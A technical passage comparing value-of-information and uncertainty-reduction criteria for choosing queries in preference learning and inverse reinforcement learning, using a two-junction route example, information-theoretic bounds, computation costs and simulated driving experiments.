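Roy and McCallum have a similar objection to methods that try to rule out as many parameter values as possible. Such methods can spend effort on parts of the parameter space that don't affect the error rate, as an agent would if it asked about the toll.

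When the user is truthful and the states are independent, asking about the most uncertain state also reduces total uncertainty the most, because each answer removes all the uncertainty about its own state and none about the others. The grid with independent rewards came close to this case, and AS did no better than random questions there. AS gained most on the grid with a single goal, where the states were closely linked and a state's uncertainty was only a rough guide to how much an answer would reduce the total.

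### Information gain

Information gain measures the expected reduction directly. For a quantity X, such as the model or the optimal policy, the information gain of a question q is

IG(q; X) = H(X) − Σ Pr(q = j) H(X | q = j)

where the sum runs over the possible answers j, and H(X | q = j) is the entropy of X after answer j. The agent can get the same number by exchanging the roles of X and the answer:

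IG(q; X) = H(q) − Σ Pr(X = x) H(q | X = x)

Here H(q) is the entropy of the answer, and the second term is the average entropy the answer would still have if the agent already knew X. The two forms are equal because the joint uncertainty about X and the answer does not depend on which the agent learns first. If H(q | X) and H(X | q) denote the averages in the formulas, then H(X) + H(q | X) = H(q) + H(X | q), and rearranging this equation turns one form into the other. Cohn uses the identity to make one of his algorithms faster.

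The second form separates the information an answer gives about X from the noise caused by the user's mistakes. If X is the model and the user is truthful, knowing X would let the agent predict every answer, so the second term is zero and information gain equals the entropy of the answer.

The careless user with α = 0.2 is right 88% of the time, so even an agent that knew this user's preferences would have 0.53 bits of uncertainty about each answer. For the question about K, answer entropy is 1 bit and information gain is 0.47 bits. For the question about J, the user's mistakes raise answer entropy from 0.72 to 0.84 bits but lower information gain from 0.72 to 0.32 bits. An agent that relied on answer entropy would therefore treat the question about J as more informative when the user is careless.

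The first form gives the same result for J. If the careless user answers "left", the entropy of the preference falls from 0.722 to 0.208 bits. If the user answers "right", it rises to 0.935 bits, because the answer contradicts a fairly confident belief and lowers its probability to 0.35. The average entropy, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.405 bits, so the gain is 0.722 − 0.405 = 0.317 bits. A single answer can thus leave the agent less certain, but entropy never increases in expectation.

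With careless users, information gain depends on the stakes, whereas the AS score depends only on which action is optimal. If the directions at K differed in value by 1 instead of 10, this user's answers would be little better than guesses. The information gain of the question about K would drop to 0.007 bits, and an agent using information gain would ask about J. An agent using AS would still ask about K. The stakes affect information gain only through the user's errors, so they have no effect when the user is truthful. How likely the agent is to reach K makes no difference in either case.

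Information gain also depends on the choice of X. If the user answers truthfully, the question about the toll provides 2 bits of information about the model and none about the optimal policy. Because the model determines the optimal policy, no answer can provide more information about the policy than about the model. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) still takes the reward function as the target, and gives the cost of human demonstrations as the reason for choosing informative ones.

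### Criteria for comparing trajectories

Comparison queries have their own selection criteria, partly because there are so many possible pairs of trajectories that an agent needs a way to generate good ones. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli consider an agent that has a belief about the user's policy and no rewards in its model. The agent shows the user two short trajectories from the same starting state, and the user picks the one closer to what their own policy would produce. The model assumes that the user makes more mistakes when the two are about equally close to that policy.

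The simpler of their two criteria is query by disagreement. The agent draws a random starting state and two policies from its belief, then simulates both policies from that state. If the trajectories differ by more than a threshold, it shows them to the user; otherwise it tries another starting state. The threshold is the difference that the modelled user would judge correctly 95% of the time. In the two-junction example, two policies drawn from the belief are more likely to turn different ways at K (probability 0.5) than at J (2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32).

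Under their other criterion, expected belief change, the agent generates a set of candidate comparisons and picks the one whose answer it expects to change its belief the most. It measures this change by summing the absolute changes in probability over all the policies. A truthful "left" at J changes the belief by 0.4 and a truthful "right" changes it by 1.6, which averages to 0.64 because "left" is four times as likely. Either answer about K changes it by 1. This criterion therefore also favours K, and like AS it does not depend on how often the agent will go there.

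Wilson and colleagues tested both criteria on four standard control problems, with a simulated user who answered according to a near-optimal policy. In the mountain car problem, where an underpowered car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, the agent needed more than 500 random comparisons to match the performance it reached with 50 comparisons chosen by expected belief change. Active selection also helped considerably in balancing a pole on a cart. It made little difference in the other two. For swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, 25 random comparisons were enough. The bicycle-balancing problem used only starting states close to balance, where good policies were common and easy to tell from bad ones. Expected belief change did slightly better than disagreement in every problem except the bicycle, but took about ten times as long to compute.

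Random selection did badly in the mountain car and pole problems because many different policies produced nearly the same behaviour, so the user often had to compare trajectories that looked alike. It also drew its policies from the agent's initial belief, ignoring the user's answers. Part of the advantage of the active criteria may therefore come from drawing candidates from an up-to-date belief rather than from how they choose among the candidates.

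In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), the system's belief is again over reward functions. It picks the comparison whose answer will remove as much as possible of the space of candidate reward functions, a criterion called volume removal. It also constructs the two trajectories to be compared, within the limits of how the car or robot can move. In simulated driving, it found the user's reward function faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not construct them. The paper also proves a bound on the number of questions needed and reports a test of the method with real people.

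If the user answers truthfully, the volume removed is the total probability of the reward functions that the answer rules out. For a question about J, "left" removes 0.2 and "right" removes 0.8, so the agent is guaranteed to remove only 0.2. Either answer about K removes 0.5. The ideal question splits the belief in half, as the questions on the line of 21 points roughly did.

If the user may answer carelessly, no answer rules out a reward function with certainty. One way to extend the criterion is to multiply the weight of each reward function by the probability of the answer under it, and to count the total weight lost as the volume removed. The weight lost after answer j is always 1 − Pr(q = j), so the criterion depends only on how evenly the agent expects the answers to divide. A query comparing two identical routes therefore gets the highest possible score. Under the Bradley–Terry model,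 the user picks either route with probability 0.5 whatever the true rewards are, so every reward function loses half its weight, and the agent's belief is unchanged once it rescales the weights to add up to 1. Two nearly identical routes score almost as high, though the answer tells the agent very little. Bıyık and colleagues identified this problem in 2019 and proposed using information gain instead.

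For the careless user with α = 0.2, the volume measures how much the agent is sure to remove whichever answer it gets, and the information gain measures how much it learns about the model.

| Question | Answer entropy (bits) | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way at J? | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Which way at K? | 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Which way at K, if the directions differ by only 1? | 1 | 0.50 | 0.007 |
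| Which of two identical routes? | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

Unlike answer entropy and volume removal, information gain can distinguish between the last three questions, because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the user. It favours questions whose answers the agent cannot predict but the user can give reliably. These questions should also be easier for a person to answer. The threshold in query by disagreement is a cruder protection against the same problem.

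### When there are no values to compare

Calculating EVOI requires knowing how much better one policy is than another. The agent that Wilson and colleagues describe has a belief about the probability that a policy is the user's, but not about how much the user would lose if the agent followed a slightly different one. Reducing uncertainty is the natural aim for such an agent. It is also the natural aim for a program that sorts documents when nobody has specified which mistakes are worse than others, and for an assistant whose user can say which of two plans is better but not by how much.

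An agent may also have a model with values but not yet know where it will use what it learns. Lopes and colleagues want to recover the user's reward function rather than only copy the user's actions, partly because the learner may differ from the user. EVOI depends on a particular starting state and set of transition probabilities, and a question that is worthless on one road network may be valuable on another. If someone later built a bypass round the toll gate, the agent would have to choose between paying the toll and taking a longer route, and the 2 bits about the toll would start to matter. An agent that expects such changes but doesn't know which are likely has a reason to reduce the entropy of its whole model. If it could assign probabilities to the possible road networks, it could instead calculate EVOI by averaging over them.

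## When the two criteria rank questions alike and when they do not

For a two-way choice and a truthful user, both criteria measure the agent's uncertainty, but only EVOI weights it by its consequences. Without discounting, the EVOI of a question about a junction is reach × stake × min(p, 1 − p), where p is the probability the agent assigns to left. The question's information gain is the entropy of p, which does not depend on reach or stake.

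Both min(p, 1 − p) and the entropy are zero when the agent is certain and increase as p approaches 0.5. The two criteria therefore rank questions about independent junctions in the same order if the junctions have the same reach and the same stake.

J and K have the same stake, but reach × stake is 9 at J and 1 at K. The agent would have to be more than 94% sure about J before a question about K was worth more. At that point, the answer about J would provide only 0.31 bits but still be worth as much as the full bit about K. The two criteria can still agree when reach is unequal. If the agent were 50% sure about J and 80% sure about K, both would select J, because the agent visits J more often and is also less certain about it.

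Even with equal reach and stakes, the two criteria can disagree if a junction has more than two exits. Suppose the agent gives three directions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 of being right at one junction, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at another. Its best guess is wrong 50% of the time at the first and 40% of the time at the second, so asking about the first has the higher EVOI. The entropies are 1 and 1.37 bits, so asking about the second has the higher information gain.

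The two criteria can also rank questions differently when the answers are not equally reliable. Suppose the agent is as likely to reach K as J, and the user is always right about J but only 75% accurate about K. On arrival, an answer would be worth 2 at J and 2.5 at K, but the information gains would be 0.72 bits at J and 0.19 bits at K, so value of information favors asking about K and uncertainty reduction favors asking about J.

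### When the task is to make a forecast

The two criteria coincide when the final decision is a probability forecast and the penalty is log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what turned out to be true. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, studies algorithms that run computations before they return a decision. Each computation is like a question, and Tuisov defines its myopic value in the same way as EVOI. For forecasts penalized by log loss, this value equals the information gain.

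Suppose the agent doesn't drive and only has to forecast the user's preference at J. If it forecasts what it believes, 0.8 for left, its expected loss is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. Any other forecast has a higher expected loss under that belief. Forecasting 0.9, for example, would raise it to 0.79 bits. The agent's lowest expected loss is therefore the entropy of its belief, and an answer reduces that loss by the information gain.

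The loss is different for an agent that has to choose a route, and the equality generally fails. Tuisov proves that the question with the highest information gain can then have an arbitrarily small fraction of the best question's value. The proof uses two independent bits, one fair and the other equal to 1 with probability q < 1/2. The agent must guess both, and the loss for a wrong guess is ε/(1 + ε) on the fair bit and 1/(1 + ε) on the biased one. Before guessing, it can ask for the value of either bit.

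With q = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit and the biased one 0.47 bits, so an agent that maximises information gain asks about the fair bit. Without an answer, it would guess that bit wrongly half the time and lose about 0.02 per mistake, so the answer is worth 0.0098. It would guess the biased bit wrongly only one time in ten but lose 0.98 per mistake, so that answer is worth 0.098, ten times as much. In general, the fair bit's answer is worth ε/(2q) times as much as the biased bit's, and this ratio falls towards zero as ε does.

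The two junctions are a milder instance of this construction. K corresponds to the fair bit and J to the biased one. Here q = 0.2, and ε = 1/9 because a mistake at K loses one ninth as much value, measured from the start, as a mistake at J. The share is 0.5/1.8, or about 0.28.

In Tuisov's case the information is already about the best decision, so measuring the entropy of the optimal policy instead of the whole model does not help. However, this is a worst-case result and gives no estimate of how often an agent will face stakes this uneven.

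### A cap on the value of a question

Information does limit value in one direction. If the loss depends only on the quantity Z that the information is about, and always lies between 0 and L_max, Tuisov shows that

value ≤ L_max × √(I/2)

where I is the information gain about Z in nats. A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

The proof measures an answer's effect on the agent's belief as the largest change in the probability of any event. The agent's lowest expected loss can change by at most L_max times that amount. In the example, L_max is 10, the expected loss of a policy that is wrong at both junctions. A truthful answer moves the belief by 0.32 on average at J and by 0.5 at K, so the values of the two questions cannot exceed 3.2 and 5. Wilson and colleagues choose comparisons by an expected belief change that is twice this average movement.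 Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that bounds the movement in terms of the information gained, then gives the final formula.

The information gains are 0.50 nats for J and 0.69 nats for K, so the caps are about 5.0 and 5.9. The true values are 1.8 and 0.5. Both caps are loose, and ranking the questions by cap puts them in the wrong order. With L_max fixed, ranking by cap is the same as ranking by information gain.

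The agent can improve the caps by applying the formula to each junction separately. A mistake at J reduces the value from the start by at most 9, and a mistake at K by at most 1, so the caps fall to 4.5 for J and 0.59 for K. The caps are now in the correct order, but only because the calculation again includes reach and stake.

Even so, the cap lets an agent discard a question whose answer would provide almost no information. Suppose the directions at K differ in value by only 1 and the user is careless, with α = 0.2. An answer about K then provides 0.007 bits. The loss over the whole journey is at most 9.1, so the cap limits the question's value to at most 0.45. An agent that already has a question worth 1.8 doesn't need to evaluate this one.

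The condition that the loss depends only on Z is easy to violate. For example, a wrong turn at a junction might cost 1 if the road taken has a place to turn round and 10 if it does not. The agent believes with probability 0.8 that left is the correct way. It knows the right-hand road has a turning place and believes the left-hand road has one with probability 0.5. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 5.5 = 1.1 if it turns left and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if it turns right, so it turns right, although left is probably correct.

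Now the agent asks whether the left-hand road has a turning place. If it does, the agent turns left and expects to lose 0.2. If not, it turns right and expects to lose 0.8. The average is 0.5, so the question is worth 0.3. But the answer gives no information about which way is correct, so an agent that tries to reduce its uncertainty about the optimal action would never ask. If Z is only the correct direction, the cap would be zero, which is wrong because the question is worth 0.3. Tuisov fixes this by adding to Z whatever else determines the loss, which here is whether the left-hand road has a turning place.

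### Choosing an entropy means choosing a loss

The log-loss result is a special case of an older idea. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, measures an experimenter's uncertainty by assigning a non-negative number to each possible belief, and defines the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in that number. Shannon's entropy is one such measure. DeGroot argues that the choice of measure should typically depend on how the experimenter will use the knowledge. If the available actions and their losses are known, the loss function should determine the measure.

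The Bayes risk, which is the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve under its current belief, links the two criteria. At J, turning left has an expected loss of 9(1 − p) from the start, and turning right has an expected loss of 9p. Both are straight lines in p. The agent takes whichever is lower, so its Bayes risk rises in a straight line to a peak at p = 0.5 and then falls in a straight line. The minimum of any set of straight lines is concave, which means it never bends upwards. A concave measure cannot rise on average when the agent receives an answer.

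Conversely, *Changes in Utility as Information* states that, under some technical conditions, every convex function of the belief is the value function of some decision problem. Reversing the sign turns utility into loss, so every concave measure of uncertainty is the Bayes risk of some decision problem. For entropy, that problem is forecasting under log loss. The expected loss of each forecast is a linear function of the belief, and entropy is the minimum of these functions.

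The difference between the tent and the curve explains why an agent can gain information that is useless to it. Suppose the user is right about J 80% of the time. The answer "left" raises the agent's belief in left from 0.8 to 0.94, and "right" lowers it to 0.5. Both beliefs lie on the same straight side of the tent, so turning left is at least as good as turning right after either answer, and the question is worth nothing. The entropy curve bends between the same two points, so the information gain is 0.18 bits, which would be useful for forecasting the user's preference.

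Four tasks, each with its own measure of uncertainty, show how the choice of loss affects the two questions:

| What the agent must do at the end | Uncertainty measure | Fall after asking about J | Fall after asking about K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast each preference, under log loss | Entropy, in bits | 0.72 | 1 |
| Forecast each preference, under squared error | 1 − Σp² | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Name each preferred direction, at 1 per mistake | min(p, 1 − p) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
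| Make the journey | Expected policy loss | 1.8 | 0.5 |

The question about K ranks higher in the first three rows because those rows weight both junctions equally. Replacing Shannon's entropy with another function of the same probabilities would not change this. In the last row, the measure is 9 × min(p, 1 − p) for J plus 1 × min(p, 1 − p) for K, and the amount by which it falls is the EVOI. In this sense, EVOI is also a form of uncertainty reduction, with uncertainty measured in lost reward.

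The measure also affects when an agent stops asking. DeGroot studies a rule under which an experimenter continues until uncertainty falls to a level fixed in advance. If the agent stops once its entropy is below 0.9 bits, it stops after an answer about K, with 0.72 bits left and an expected loss of 1.8. After an answer about J, it has 1 bit left and asks again, although its expected loss is only 0.5.

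Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, turn DeGroot's idea into a search method. Bayesian optimisation looks for the highest point of a function that is expensive to measure, such as the performance of a new material, and each measurement is a query. In their method, the designer specifies what the search must deliver and the loss for each possible result. Uncertainty is defined as the lowest expected loss under the current belief, and the method chooses the measurement expected to reduce this uncertainty most.

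Several established methods are special cases. If the search must return a probability distribution over the location of the peak, scored by log loss, the method is entropy search, which reduces Shannon entropy. If it must return a single point, and the loss is minus the function's value there, the method is the knowledge gradient, which is EVOI under another name. If that point must be one already measured, the method is expected improvement.

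The designer can also specify a task that none of these methods fits. One example allows several guesses at the peak and counts only the best. At junction J, an agent that could try both directions and keep the better result would have no use for an answer, even though 0.72 bits of uncertainty would remain.

Neiswanger and colleagues tested their method on finding five high points that were also far apart. On a test function with many peaks, it concentrated its measurements around five of them. The knowledge gradient put most of its measurements on the highest peak, and another method, which always measured where its prediction was least certain, spread its measurements over the whole area. Their method also did better at finding five well-separated places in the United States with high vaccination rates. Neiswanger and colleagues scored these results with the loss that their method minimises,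 and they compared their method with general-purpose ones because no specialised ones existed. The results therefore show how much worse a search can do when its criterion does not match a known task, but they do not show that the method searches better in general.

### Questions that are better for every task

Some pairs of questions have the same order under every loss function. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) treats an experiment as a table that gives the probability of each result under each state of the world, and a query has the same form. One experiment is more informative than another if a statistician can do at least as well with it in every decision problem.

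Adding noise to an experiment's results, which economists call garbling, makes the experiment no more informative and usually less so. A statistician with the original experiment can always add the noise afterwards, and so can do anything the garbled version allows. Blackwell proved the converse when there are only two states: if one experiment is more informative than another, the second is a garbling of the first. Whether this held for more states was still unknown in 1951, but QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the completed theorem, which shows that it does. The theorem also includes a third equivalent condition, due to DeGroot, which is that the more informative experiment reduces expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure.

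A careless answer about J is a garbling of a truthful one, meaning a version with random noise added, so every measure ranks the truthful answer at least as high. QuantEcon's lecture compares two signals about two equally likely states, one right 80% of the time and the other 60%. Randomly flipping a third of the better signal's results produces the worse signal. The better signal reduces entropy by 0.193 nats and the worse one by 0.020. If uncertainty is measured by 1 − Σp² instead, the reductions are 0.18 and 0.02.

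The measures rank the signals in the same order but differ on how much better the better signal is. It is nine or ten times as good under these two measures. For an agent that must choose between two directions with a stake of 1, the signals are worth 0.3 and 0.1, so the better one is worth only three times as much. If it cost five times as much, the choice of signal could depend on the measure.

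Most pairs of questions, including J and K, have no fixed order. Adding noise to an answer about J can't produce an answer about K, or the reverse, so by Blackwell's theorem each question is better for some task. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) shows that this holds even if the belief and the available actions are fixed and only the utility can vary. Higher information gain therefore doesn't make a question better for every task, as QuantEcon's lecture also notes.

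J and K also stay unordered if we fix the measure and require one question to reduce it at least as much as the other under every belief. Feldman studies orderings of this kind in *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments*. An agent already certain about J gains nothing by asking about it but may still gain by asking about K, and the reverse holds for an agent already certain about K. This is true whether the measure is entropy or expected policy loss.

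### When the task is still unknown

The best argument for reducing uncertainty is that an agent may have to ask a question before it knows which task it will use the answer for. The usual reply is that the agent can average the expected value of information (EVOI) over the possible tasks.

Suppose the agent asks its question, then learns which road network it will use, and then sets out. Let r be the probability of reaching J on that network, and 1 − r the probability of reaching K. The question about J is worth 2r and the question about K is worth 5(1 − r). Only the average of r matters. The question about J is better if that average is above 5/7 (about 0.71).

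An agent that knows nothing about the network and treats the two junctions alike would use an average of 0.5. The question about K would then be worth 2.5 and the question about J only 1, so EVOI selects the same question as information gain. The two criteria agree when the junctions are equal in reach, and this agent treats them as equal because it knows nothing about the task.

Suppose the agent will probably use the original network, where r is 0.9, but may have to use one it knows nothing about. The question about J is still better unless the chance of having to use the unknown network is above 46%.

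Entropy itself can be written as an average over tasks. Suppose the agent has to choose a direction at a junction but does not yet know which mistake will be more serious. It draws a number c at random between 0 and 1. Turning right when the user prefers left will cost 1/c, and turning left when the user prefers right will cost 1/(1 − c). The agent learns c before it turns, and takes the direction with the lower expected loss. Averaged over c, that loss is

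∫₀¹ min(p/c, (1 − p)/(1 − c)) dc

which equals the entropy of p in nats. For p = 0.8 the integral gives 0.50, the same figure as before.

An agent that reduces entropy therefore chooses its questions as if it expected this mixture of tasks at every junction, with every junction equally important. In some of these tasks, one of the two mistakes causes an extremely large loss. The mixture may suit an agent that knows nothing about its future tasks, but a designer who knows more has no reason to prefer it.

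The toll gate shows how far entropy can overstate the value of preparing for change. Asking about the toll provides 2 bits, but the answer affects the route only if someone builds a bypass. If the detour cost 1.5, the agent would expect to lose 1.5 without asking and 1 after asking, so the question would be worth 0.5, the most it could be worth at any detour cost. Even if the bypass were certain, asking about J would be worth more than three times as much as asking about the toll.

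A weakness of this reply is that someone has to supply the distribution over tasks. If the designer never thought of a bypass, the toll question has an EVOI of zero, even though its answer would still be expected to reduce the model's entropy. An agent that tries to learn about everything is partly protected against such omissions, but it uses up questions that could have helped with the tasks the designer did foresee.

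An agent could also assign no probabilities to tasks and instead minimize its largest possible regret. If r can be anything from 0 to 1, asking about J could forgo a gain of up to 5, in the case where the agent always reaches K, while asking about K could forgo at most 2. The agent would therefore ask about K, as it would under information gain. If the stake at K were only 1, the largest regrets would be 0.5 for asking about J and 2 for asking about K, so the agent would ask about J. Information gain would still favor K, because the entropies would be the same.

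### The belief behind both criteria

Both criteria are limited by the accuracy of the belief they start from. When Cohn and colleagues compare EMG with Active Sampling, both methods use the same prior over reward functions and the same model of how the user answers, so an error in the prior or the answer model affects both methods.

Suppose the evidence justifies assigning left a probability of 0.8 at J, but an overconfident agent starts at 0.99. The agent calculates an EVOI of 0.09 and an entropy of 0.08 bits for J, so it asks about K under either criterion. Under the justified probability, asking about J is worth 1.8 and asking about K is worth 0.5.

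A wrong answer model can hurt an agent that uses EVOI more than one that uses information gain. Suppose the agent assumes truthful answers, but its user is right only 75% of the time. An agent using EVOI asks about J and follows the answer. It would have been right at J 80% of the time without asking, so the question lowers its reward by 0.45 on average. An agent using information gain asks about K instead, which raises its average reward by 0.25. It does better only by luck, because it calculated information gain with the same wrong model and is just as overconfident in the answer.

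EVOI also depends on estimates that entropy does not use. If the agent thinks it will reach J with probability 0.9 but the true probability is 0.1, it asks a question worth 0.2 when it could have asked one worth 4.5. Tuisov lists such misranking, caused by a wrong model, among the limitations of value-based selection. An agent that uses entropy would ask about K regardless of its estimates of reach probabilities. In the problems that Cohn and colleagues study, the agent knows the transition probabilities or can simulate them, so the main risk is error in its beliefs about rewards and its model of the user's answers.

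## What each criterion costs to compute

EVOI uses estimates that entropy does not need, and these also take time to compute. The agent has to solve a planning problem for every possible answer to every question on its list, and it has to repeat this after the user answers before it can choose the next question.

### Counting planning problems

Suppose the agent has a finite list of candidate reward functions and is choosing among action queries. Under either criterion it begins by solving the MDP once for each reward function and storing the values Q∗, because the formula for the user's answers needs them. To choose a question by EVOI, it then follows these steps:

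1. Take one answer to one question, and update the belief as if the user had given it.
2. Solve the MDP for the average reward under that belief, and note the value from the current state.
3. Repeat for every answer and every question, then ask the question with the highest average value.

Active Sampling (AS) takes less computation because it requires no new planning. It looks up the stored solutions, weights them by the current belief and adds up each state's mean entropy.

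When the real answer arrives, the agent updates its belief once. To choose another query, it then repeats the sums with new weights if it uses AS, or does a new round of planning if it uses EVOI. An agent using AS still has to plan once before it acts, whereas one using EVOI already has its new policy because it planned for that answer in advance.

With R reward functions, n questions and k answers to each, both methods solve R planning problems at the start, and EVOI solves another n × k each time the agent asks a question. Cohn and colleagues compared the two on a grid of 441 squares, with four possible moves and 2,500 candidate reward functions. The table gives the counts for choosing among questions about all 441 squares. It also includes information gain, for which the agent imagines each answer but does not plan for it.

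| | EVOI | Information gain | AS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning problems before the first question | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Imagined belief updates per question asked | 1,764 | 1,764 | 0 |
| New planning problems per question asked | 1,764 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning problems to choose five questions | 11,320 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

AS also adds up about 4.4 million stored entries per question, but planning takes far more arithmetic. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly recalculates the value of every action in every state. With γ = 0.9, it needs 66 rounds to reduce its error to a thousandth of the initial value, and the 1,764 planning problems together take about 205 million recalculations. With γ = 0.99, they take about 2.1 billion. A longer horizon therefore slows each EVOI choice but doesn't change how much adding AS requires.

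Averaging the reward functions on this grid takes 1.9 billion multiplications per question, because the agent has to average 2,500 functions over 441 squares for each imagined answer. If the reward were linear in a few parameters, the agent could average the parameters instead, with a small fraction of the multiplications.

The agent cannot use the stored solutions instead of solving the new planning problems, because the best policy for an average reward may not be optimal under any single reward function. Suppose junction K had a third road that was worth 8 whichever direction the user preferred. An agent that knew the preference would never take that road, so no stored policy includes it. An agent that is 50% sure should take it, since left and right are worth only 5 each on average.

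Cohn calls a selection method efficient only if the number of planning problems does not depend on the number of candidate questions. Evaluating every question by EVOI is generally not efficient in this sense, but some problems have a structure that makes planning unnecessary. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) considers an agent that must pick one item and can measure items first. If the items are independent, the agent needs to compare only two numbers for each result, as in calculating VPI. EVOI is about as easy to compute for the two junctions, because it follows directly from reach, stake and the chance of a mistake.

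### When the agent has to sample

AS takes little compute because the list of reward functions is finite. If rewards can take any value, the agent must sample reward functions from its belief. Lopes and colleagues do this with a random walk that Ramachandran and Amir designed. The walk moves between neighbouring points on a grid of reward functions, and it accepts or rejects each move by comparing the probabilities of the two points. Each probability depends on Q∗, so the agent must solve an MDP for every reward function the walk tries.

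In the basic version, the agent repeats the walk after every answer, which Lopes and colleagues describe as very time-consuming. If the agent can scale every reward down to at most 1/M, where M is the number of unknown rewards, the number of samples that guarantees a given accuracy grows roughly as M². Otherwise, it grows roughly as M⁶e²ᴹ. Going from 10 unknown rewards to 20 multiplies the number of samples by about 4 in the first case and about 31 billion in the second.

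Under these conditions AS loses much of its advantage. If the walk solves 10,000 MDPs after each answer, EVOI adds little by solving 48 more for 16 questions with three answers each. The agent can save work by reweighting its old samples, but fewer of them remain useful after each question. If each truthful answer rules out half of them, about 31 of 1,000 remain after five questions.

Some questions, such as transition queries, also have a continuous range of answers. A transition query asks for a set of probabilities, and the agent cannot plan for every possible set. Cohn instead draws a model from the belief, reads off the answer it implies, updates the belief and plans. Because the transitions are uncertain, he also estimates the value of each new policy by averaging over models drawn from the updated belief. In the small tree and grid problems, he found 200 samples sufficient for transition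 queries and 500 for reward queries. Even in the grid, sampling 200 answers to each of the 32 transition queries would mean solving 6,400 planning problems. AS does not apply here, since Lopes and colleagues designed it for action queries with known transitions.

*The Last Expectation* (Friedli, Papaioannou and Straub, 2026) examines how to sample more efficiently when every possible measurement result needs its own optimisation. Plain sampling is inefficient when few results would change the decision. If only one result in a hundred would change it, a sample of 100 results has a 37% chance of containing none that do, and the measurement can then appear to have no value.

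Part of the remedy is choosing between two equivalent formulas for EVOI. One averages the gain, as EMG does, and the other averages the value after the answer and subtracts the present value. For a truthful user at J, the second formula gives the correct EVOI of 1.8 from a single sample, because the value after either answer is 9.5. The gain is 0 or 9 depending on the answer, and its average over 100 samples has a standard error of 0.36. For the careless user with α = 0.2, averaging the gains is slightly more accurate, with a standard error of 0.12 compared with 0.13.

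Friedli and colleagues show that a weighted combination of the two formulas is at least as accurate as either alone, if the agent uses the best weight. They also test importance sampling, which draws decision-changing results more often than they would naturally occur and then corrects for the oversampling. The best single technique varied across their three test problems, which include metal fatigue and slope stability, but suitable combinations consistently improved on plain sampling.

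### The driving experiments

Cohn and colleagues measured the effect of computation time in a simulated driving task. The agent controls a car on a highway and at each step moves left, moves right or does nothing. The other cars travel at random constant speeds and never change lanes. Speeds are continuous, so there are infinitely many states. The agent has no explicit transition function but can simulate the outcomes of its actions.

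The agent describes a state with 68 yes-or-no features. Five give its lane, and three indicate whether it is colliding with, tailgating or trailing another car. The remaining 60 indicate whether it would hit another car at each of 20 future times, in its own lane and in the lanes on either side. The reward depends on only four features: colliding, tailgating, trailing and driving on the shoulder. The agent knows the weight for driving on the shoulder is −0.2 and has 1,000 candidate settings for the other three weights.

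The experimenters could not compute exact values because there were infinitely many states, so they used Sarsa(λ), a reinforcement learning method, to learn approximate values from simulated driving. The simulated user followed a policy based on these approximations, so its answers were often suboptimal for its own rewards. The experimenters therefore set α to 40, which represents high confidence in the answers but allows for some inconsistency. A user with this α would name the better of two actions 98% of the time when their values differ by 0.1.

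The agent asked its questions before it entered the road, so the experimenters averaged policy loss over possible starting states. The agent could not consider every question, so they drew candidates at random to avoid favouring either method. In their implementation, AS evaluated a candidate about 200 times faster than EMG, even though both used stored value functions.

In the first driving test, each method had a fixed amount of time to choose one question. AS found a better question when time was short, but extra time did not help it. EMG kept improving and overtook AS at about 3 seconds. Judging by the candidate numbers in the later sequence test, EMG had evaluated about three random questions by then, and AS could have scored about 600. AS probably stopped improving because a longer search finds states where the best action is more uncertain, but not states where a mistake has worse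 consequences.

Cohn and colleagues also tested a hybrid that uses AS as a filter. AS ranks 16 randomly drawn questions, and EMG evaluates them in that order until time runs out. The agent then asks the question with the highest EVOI among those evaluated. The hybrid did at least as well as both other methods at every time limit.

The next test covered sequences of up to seven questions, with these settings:

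| Method | Candidates scored by AS | Candidates evaluated by EMG | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | 400 | 0 | About 2 seconds |
| EMG | 0 | 2 | About 2 seconds |
| Hybrid | 16 | 2 | About 2 seconds |
| EMG with more time | 0 | 4 | About 4 seconds |

AS did better than EMG with two candidates, and the hybrid did better than both. Filtering added only about 4% to the computation needed to evaluate two questions with EMG. EMG with four candidates had the lowest policy loss overall, but the hybrid did better for the first two questions with about half the computation.

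Larger candidate sets continued to help EMG and the hybrid but not AS. In a shorter account of the driving comparison, Cohn and colleagues report that EMG with 16 candidates outperformed AS with as many as 1,024. At the speeds above, EMG would need about 16 seconds per question and AS about 5, so the comparison was not at equal time. Still, the result suggests that AS did worse because of its criterion rather than too short a search.

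All these results come from one driving task with a simulated user. The task had no fixed starting state, so AS was not penalized for asking about places far from the agent. This weakness would be more apparent for an agent with a definite starting point, like the one in the two-junction example.

### How the hybrid can miss a valuable question

The hybrid works if AS ranks the valuable questions near the top. In the two-junction example, AS ranks K above J, even though asking about J gains more. If the agent has time for only one EMG evaluation, it evaluates K, asks about it and gains 0.5. With time for both evaluations, it asks about J and gains 1.8.

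The loss can be larger with more candidates. Suppose 15 junctions replace K and split K's 10% chance of a visit equally, and the agent is 50% sure of the user's preference at each. AS ranks all 15 above J, because the agent is already 80% sure about J. A hybrid that passes only two of the 16 candidates to EMG therefore never evaluates J, and it asks a question worth 0.03. If EMG evaluated two candidates drawn at random, they would include J one time in eight, and the average gain would be about 0.25.

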